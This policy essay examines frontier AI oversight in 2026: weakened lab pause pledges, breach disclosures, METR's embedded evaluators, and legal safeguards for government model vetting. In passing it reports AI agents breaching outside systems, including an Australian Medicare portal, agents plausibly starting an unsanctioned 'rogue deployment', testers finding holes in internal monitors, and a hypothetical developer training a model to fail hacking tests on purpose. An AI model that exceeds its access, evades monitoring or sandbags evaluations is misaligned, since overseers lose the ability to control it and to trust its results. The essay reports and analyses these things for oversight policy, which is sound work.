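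thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, identifies David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who blames the companies' culture more than their rules, as the lead writer of Astra's system card. thezvi similarly argues that people who are determined to get around a rule can always find a way, so rules are of little use in a company whose staff don't share their purpose.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

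Anthropic changed a published rule after it came into conflict with competition. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. If Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can alter it at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement. The policy lists what Anthropic will do by itself separately from what it thinks every developer should have to do. thezvi points out an awkward consequence. If the second list describes what it would take to keep the industry safe, Anthropic's own measures are insufficient by its own account wherever they fall short of that list.

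The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, some by making the promise depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this is a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Because four competitors have loosened the same kind of promise, competition is a more likely explanation than the character of any one company.

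Publicity made the change embarrassing for Anthropic but didn't prevent it. SB 53 didn't prevent it either, because the law lets a company revise its framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and filtering questions about biology very aggressively. The biology filters, which the RSP called for, are probably the best example of a published rule changing a company's conduct. No law required them when Anthropic introduced them, and they hinder paying customers who ask innocent questions.

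Even this safeguard didn't always work as intended. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had missed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders who had read that the classifiers existed couldn't have known about the gap.

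They learned of it because version 3.0 of the RSP provides for these periodic reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because the August one contained alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. The new policy therefore commits Anthropic to less restraint than the old one but has led it to disclose more about its mistakes. Those disclosures help anyone who wants evidence for future laws, but they don't replace the promise to stop.

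### Admitting breaches

Published standards explain little about how companies disclosed the breaches of 2026. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so the next day. Hugging Face was already investigating in public, so staying silent would have been very risky for OpenAI.

Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary, because nobody had accused it of anything. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident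 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. Claude might overlook the same kinds of misconduct as the Claude models it was checking, so the search provides less assurance than its size suggests. But a company that only wanted to look open could have stopped at three incidents. OpenAI's example prompted the first search and the work for METR exposed the fourth case, so neither discovery depended on a published rule.

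A company that discloses a breach can still be the first to explain it. Calvin notes that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked that claim back.

OpenAI was slower to inform Australia. It learned in August that its agents had breached a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but didn't tell Australia until September 10, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing what the agents had done. But it also began releasing Astra on September 3, and a company about to launch its most powerful model has an obvious reason to postpone news that its agents have broken into a government system. The order of events doesn't prove that the launch caused the delay.

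The American frontier laws wouldn't have made OpenAI notify the victim any sooner, because their deadlines only cover reports to the state's own officials. A foreign government may therefore depend on the developer's goodwill, or its fear that the incident will become public anyway.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Outside evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan for slowing AI development, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also normally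 withholds the architecture of its models, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it may share details when the stakes are high enough.

A separate METR project shows how much such access can reveal. The RSP sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that by then, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to check.

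METR published its results on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By simple arithmetic, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, slightly below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, AI alone would raise it well above the threshold.

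In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings as a sign that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public version of the August risk report understated how much development was speeding up.

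Readers of Anthropic's documents would have struggled to find this out. METR saw scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public could use, and the acceleration is much harder to see without those scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 on the same index by including unreleased models. METR could also weigh the company's internal evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence.

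The published threshold gave METR something definite to measure against, but its effect on Anthropic's conduct is less certain. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stood against its policy. If those measures match what the policy calls for, they will be decent evidence that the threshold mattered, though Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

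Evaluators with access can also test whether safeguards work, including how easily an agent could evade monitoring, which a company may not reveal in its framework. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents used inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. In separate projects, outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and three weeks attacking OpenAI's. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

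### How independent the evaluators are

METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026. The table includes Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team but was written under older terms.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the companies could do |
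|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Best internal models, raw reasoning, other non-public information | Redact non-public information, or withdraw without anyone announcing it; no veto over the final report |
| Review of the misalignment chapter, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic did neither |
| Study of the pace of AI research, August to October | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |
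| Embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Redact narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object in public |

METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on the companies affected the pilot. It needs good working relationships with them, so it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't very relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which investors, customers and legislators would probably want. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how much harsher the report might otherwise have been.

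Redactions limited the November study more. The public can't check the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The trade-off is difficult, but the embedded team's right to dispute redactions in public is an improvement, because the team can at least warn readers that a cut matters.

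Evaluators can also leak the secrets they hold. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The possibility of leaks gives companies a fair reason to limit some access, but not to limit what evaluators can say about risk.

METR's finances are a smaller concern. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free use of them, and donors committed about $71 million to it within six months. Other evaluators are less independent. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur,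 mais impose des limites*. Faculty's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an authority that can give the bank orders. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. If METR's team decided that a model was too dangerous to use even inside Anthropic, it could tell the public, but Anthropic would still decide whether to switch the model off. OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's arrangement but hadn't presented a plan by mid-October.

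## What would keep government vetting from being arbitrary

An outside evaluator like METR can warn the public about a model, but only a government can make the company switch it off. Many people who want the government to have that power dislike how officials used it against Fable 5 as much as people who fear the power do. Transformer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, yet called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Brad Carson of ARI, quoted by MacKenzie in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, wants the government to be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but through a "clear, rules-based process". The Cato Institute also complains that officials act without fixed criteria, but is much more worried about the power itself. The two sides disagree about whether rules could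 constrain officials enough to make the power safe to grant.

### What American courts call arbitrary

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court explained the phrase in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had told car makers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, then cancelled the requirement before it took effect. It reasoned that most makers would choose belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

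Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts led to its choice. Its decision is arbitrary if it relies on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges can uphold a decision they disagree with, but they consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not reasons its lawyers supply later.

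Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably fail this test. According to Bloomberg, it didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Kessler's explanation to Congress in July would have come too late. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models. Lawfare, a site on national security law, pointed out that barring them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If the agency never considered this, it ignored an important part of the problem.

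But the *State Farm* test doesn't apply to the letter, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this part of the APA. The test would normally cover a new agency that Congress created to vet models, unless Congress exempted that one too. It would cover the federal agency supervising a private body such as Google's FARO, but not the private body itself. A court might also refuse to hear a challenge to the voluntary federal review, because the APA covers final decisions with legal consequences and a developer is formally free to ignore that review.

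Courts are stricter when officials license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the film censorship case, Ronald Freedman had been convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state board. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned the conviction because a cinema that disagreed with the board could wait months for a judge's ruling. The Court required censors to go to court quickly if they wanted to ban a film.

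In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property. The mayor had to state his reasons for a refusal, but no criteria limited what those reasons could be. The Court reasoned that a newspaper might soften its coverage to keep its permit, and that a judge would struggle to tell whether the mayor was punishing it. The newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit and being refused.

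It isn't clear that either case applies to AI models. The closest precedent involves the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, relying on *Freedman* and *Lakewood*, because the licensing scheme had no firm deadlines, court review or real criteria. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew the opinion after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

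Nobody can read a model's weights to learn from them, as programmers do with source code. A customer of a closed model sees only its answers, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech needs adequate standards and effective court review, but not all of *Freedman*'s procedures. A rule about hacking ability might well count as that kind of system. Developers therefore can't rely on the First Amendment to protect them from arbitrary vetting, and Congress would have to write the protections into a statute.

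### Seven tests for a vetting system

The cases still give a good idea of what such a statute would need:

1. Authority fixed in advance: a law that existed before the dispute allows this official to take this step.
2. Published criteria: a developer can find out beforehand what would get its model restricted, which the newspaper in Lakewood could not.
3. Evidence shown to the developer: the company can see the case against its model and answer it.
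4. Equal treatment of equal models: officials treat two models with the same dangerous ability and similar safeguards alike.
5. Written reasons: officials explain the decision when they make it, as *State Farm* requires.
6. A time limit: neither a review nor a temporary restriction can drag on, the problem in *Freedman*.
7. Appeal: someone independent of the officials can overturn the decision.

The test on evidence comes from the constitutional right to due process, and it can apply even in national security cases. After President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Equal treatment is standard in American administrative law, which generally requires an agency to explain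 why it treats similar cases differently.

The table applies the tests to two powers the US government has used, three proposals and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's column shows the results if lawmakers adopt all the optional safeguards in its June framework.

| | Fable directive | Voluntary federal review | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Google's FARO | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
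| Authority fixed in advance | Disputed: old statute, new use | Executive order, no new statute | Yes | Yes, to test but not to block | Supervised by an agency; powers unspecified | Yes |
| Published criteria | No | No, classified | Partly: violations listed, "significant" risk undefined | Not yet; CAISI would write them | Planned | Partly: broad duties and a voluntary code |
| Evidence shown to developer | Only verbally, says Anthropic | Unknown | Mostly, through reports and reviews | Yes, CAISI's findings | Yes, before the final audit report | Yes, with a chance to respond |
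| Equal treatment | Doubtful | Unknown; open-weight models exempt | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, under general EU law |
| Written reasons | Legal basis but no explanation | Unknown | Unspecified, but a lawsuit would need them | Yes, as findings | Yes, in a confidential report | Yes |
| Time limit | None | 30 days, but none on the partner stage | Yes for temporary measures; length unspecified | Yes; length unspecified | Unspecified | None on how long a measure lasts |
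| Appeal | Inside the department; constitutional claims in court | Unknown | Yes, fast court review | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, to the EU courts |

OpenAI's plan avoids much of the problem because CAISI couldn't block a model. What the plan leaves unspecified would matter far more if Congress added that power. The EU guards well against arbitrary decisions because the AI Act borrows procedural rights from older product safety rules. Before the Commission restricts a model, it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to be heard. In urgent cases, it can act first, but it has to hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

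Whether the Fable directive treated similar models alike depends on whether they are compared by the jailbreak's output or by their overall hacking ability. Just Security, another legal site, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Anthropic says its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the jailbreak's output. If officials were worried only about that output, they should have restricted Haiku and several rival models as well. They could reply that Fable 5 was much better at hacking overall, so a hole in its safeguards was more dangerous. That might be a good reason, but nobody can assess it without knowing what the officials tested.

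Commerce could have met more of the tests with powers it already had. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. An entry on that list describes a technology and applies to every company that has it. In January 2020 Commerce used a special category of the list for software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, and entries in that category expire after a year unless Commerce extends them. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule had even set a written threshold for AI, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A list entry wouldn't have settled whether using a model counts as an export, but every developer would have known whether its models were covered.

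The voluntary review has the most unknowns. The order protects a developer's confidential information and intellectual property, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), but it does less to protect the developer's legal position. Officials share the threshold for covered models with developers only "as appropriate", Axios reports, so a company may not know whether it is near the line. Meanwhile, the government has given the companies more deadlines, but developers can't tell from them how officials will decide about their next models. On December 3, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

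### What the safeguards cost

An agency that has to sue before it can act may lose days while people misuse a model. But a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side. Courts can also protect developers. According to the digital rights group EFF, a preliminary injunction kept the government's earlier sanctions on Anthropic from taking effect. Expertise is a harder problem than speed, because a judge might have only a weekend to decide which of two biologists is right about a virus. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, but a hearing would still make officials commit to an explanation.

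Developers can game published criteria. Suppose a law restricts any model that solves more than 50 of 100 published hacking problems. A developer whose model solves 55 could train it to fail six of them and release it with a score of 49, even though it would be just as dangerous. Keeping the problems secret, as Hassabis proposes, would mostly prevent this, and the agency could still publish the cutoff score.

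Keeping a test's problems secret doesn't make the test good, however. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test's settings. A threshold can therefore be public, precise and the same for every developer, and still have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer blocked under it would at least know why, and could show a court or the agency that the test was poor.

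A list of violations may also miss a new danger. Anthropic's framework covers only four kinds of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can persuade enough people to withdraw their savings to start a run on a bank. That fits none of the four, so an agency tied to the list couldn't act. Lawmakers could let the agency add categories through the usual public process. As Khan writes in her critique of OpenAI's blueprint, an agency that changes binding rules normally has to invite comments and justify each change. The process protects developers from sudden reversals and makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private, but it takes months.

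Showing evidence to a developer can expose an intelligence source, and publishing full reasons can teach attackers a jailbreak. The government can avoid most of these risks by giving the developer the unclassified evidence, the judge everything and the public a summary. Equal treatment also takes time, because officials have to test comparable models before they know which ones to treat alike. A law could let them restrict the first model immediately as long as they tested its closest rivals within a few weeks.

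### How the FDA holds a trial and the FAA certifies an aircraft

Two American regulators have faced these trade-offs for decades. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends its plans and data to the FDA. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops it. FDA regulations list the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to the participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk.

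Before ordering a hold, the FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. Officials can order the hold by telephone, but they have to explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered all the objections, the agency has 30 days to reply. The company can also take a dispute to more senior officials.

A clinical hold meets most of the seven tests without slowing the FDA in an emergency. The FDA can stop a trial because it has too little information, without proving that the drug is dangerous. A similar rule would be especially useful for AI, because officials could act when a developer had tested too little to know the risk. Under both the FDA's 30-day clock and the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint, the applicant may proceed if the government doesn't respond in time. That default is safer at the FDA because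 the agency has a large expert staff and can stop the trial later. A trial also has a limited number of participants, while a bad model could reach millions of people on its first day.

The procedure has weak points too. A hold has no maximum length, and no judge has to confirm it. The FDA generally keeps pending trial applications confidential, so the public often learns of a hold only when the company announces it.

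The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI regulation, does better on published criteria. A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft design meets detailed public standards, and the FAA must certify a design that does. When a design has an unusual feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it, normally after asking for public comment. An AI agency could use the same method for a danger that isn't on its list, and would then have to apply the new condition to every model with the same ability.

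Published rules don't ensure that a regulator understands what it is approving, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf because it lacks the staff to do it all. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change, and the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

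The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. Even after the second crash, it said for two days that it had no basis to ground them, and it did so only when new evidence connected the two accidents. An agency that waits for solid evidence will sometimes act too late.

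In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and forbade companies to interfere with them. AI proposals contain similar delegation. Google would have developers attest to their own compliance, and both Anthropic and OpenAI would rely on private evaluators. Delegation failed at Boeing mainly because the FAA no longer understood the work it had delegated. An AI agency would therefore need staff who could repeat at least some of the evaluators' tests.

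### Emergency orders that lapse

In Loveless' *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argues that if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and debate the technical merits later. This argument is reasonable for the first few days, but it gets weaker with time because officials can test the model while it is offline.

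Suppose a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, and officials estimate a 5% chance that attackers would do $10 billion of damage if the model stayed online for two weeks. The expected damage is $500 million, so a two-week shutdown costing $280 million is worth it. If testing during those weeks lowers the chance to 1%, the expected damage over the next two weeks is $100 million, so extending the shutdown would do more harm than good. An open-ended order gives officials little reason to redo the calculation.

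A statute could let a senior official order a model offline immediately, but only if the official stated in writing what harm a delay would risk. The developer would get the reasons and the unclassified evidence within two days. The government would have to go to court within, say, three days, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal court rules set 14 days as the normal limit for a restraining order issued without hearing the other side. Anthropic's framework has a similar safeguard but does not specify the period.

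The automatic lapse matters because developers may be afraid to sue. Anthropic negotiated over the Fable directive, while another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged it in court. If an order lapsed automatically, the government would have to start the case, so a developer could get a judge's decision and still stay on good terms with officials.

A 14-day order issued on June 12 would have lapsed on June 26, the day Lutnick first eased the controls. Fable 5 might not have come back much sooner, but Commerce would have had to show a judge what it had found, and Anthropic could have presented its comparison with Haiku 4.5. The R Street Institute complained that the directive was mandatory preclearance with even less process than the voluntary framework. A court deadline would have addressed much of that complaint while still letting the government act on a Friday evening.

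Officials could abuse this power by issuing a new order every 14 days, so a renewal should require new evidence. They could also call everything an emergency. The FAA's procedure for suspending a certificate guards against this by letting the holder ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, whether there really is an emergency. The board has five days to answer and must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing. A similar board for AI could have the technical staff and security clearances that most judges lack, and a court could review its decisions.

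Emergency orders help least with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Officials would have to impose any temporary restriction before release, so they would need to see the model early.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

OpenAI's plan depends on CAISI, and several other proposals would give its parent department new duties, but the center is poorly equipped for this work. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its funding at $10million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also lost staff. Its director was fired in April, within days of being hired, and Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris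 Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

No statute makes the center permanent or lets it demand access to a model, so developers can limit what it sees.

If each specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the whole $10 million budget would pay for about 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each evaluation takes eight specialists 60 days. On an average day, more than three evaluations would be under way, occupying about 26 people. The other seven would have to write standards, certify private assessors, handle classified data and run the center. There would be no spare staff if three developers finished models in the same week.

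CAISI has shown that it can test models, but OpenAI's blueprint would give it the harder job of assessing every leading model for hacking, weapons, loss of control and AI-driven research, by a legal deadline and with results that could survive a challenge. Some of the methods don't exist yet. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an agent acts in the real world, even when it only books a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

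CAISI's present budget is therefore too small for what OpenAI proposes. The $100 million a year that Khan interprets the House draft as providing would pay for a serious staff, though hiring them would take time. The government would have less to do at first under Anthropic's framework. Five developers would produce about ten risk reports a year, which an agency would have to read along with the system cards and the independent reviews. A small team could manage that, but it would need lawyers and enough technical skill to notice a poor evaluation.

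More money wouldn't make the center independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings for political reasons or to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and funding. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble telling, because the center has stopped publishing its reports. If the White House can influence the test results, written criteria and a right of appeal give a developer much less protection, since the judge would rely on those results.

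The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centers outside the agencies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified assessments. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper also suggests that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. But the Defense Department would pick the research centers, and it pays for much of their work. Anthropic, which that department labelled a supply chain risk, could fairly ask for a tester with a different sponsor.
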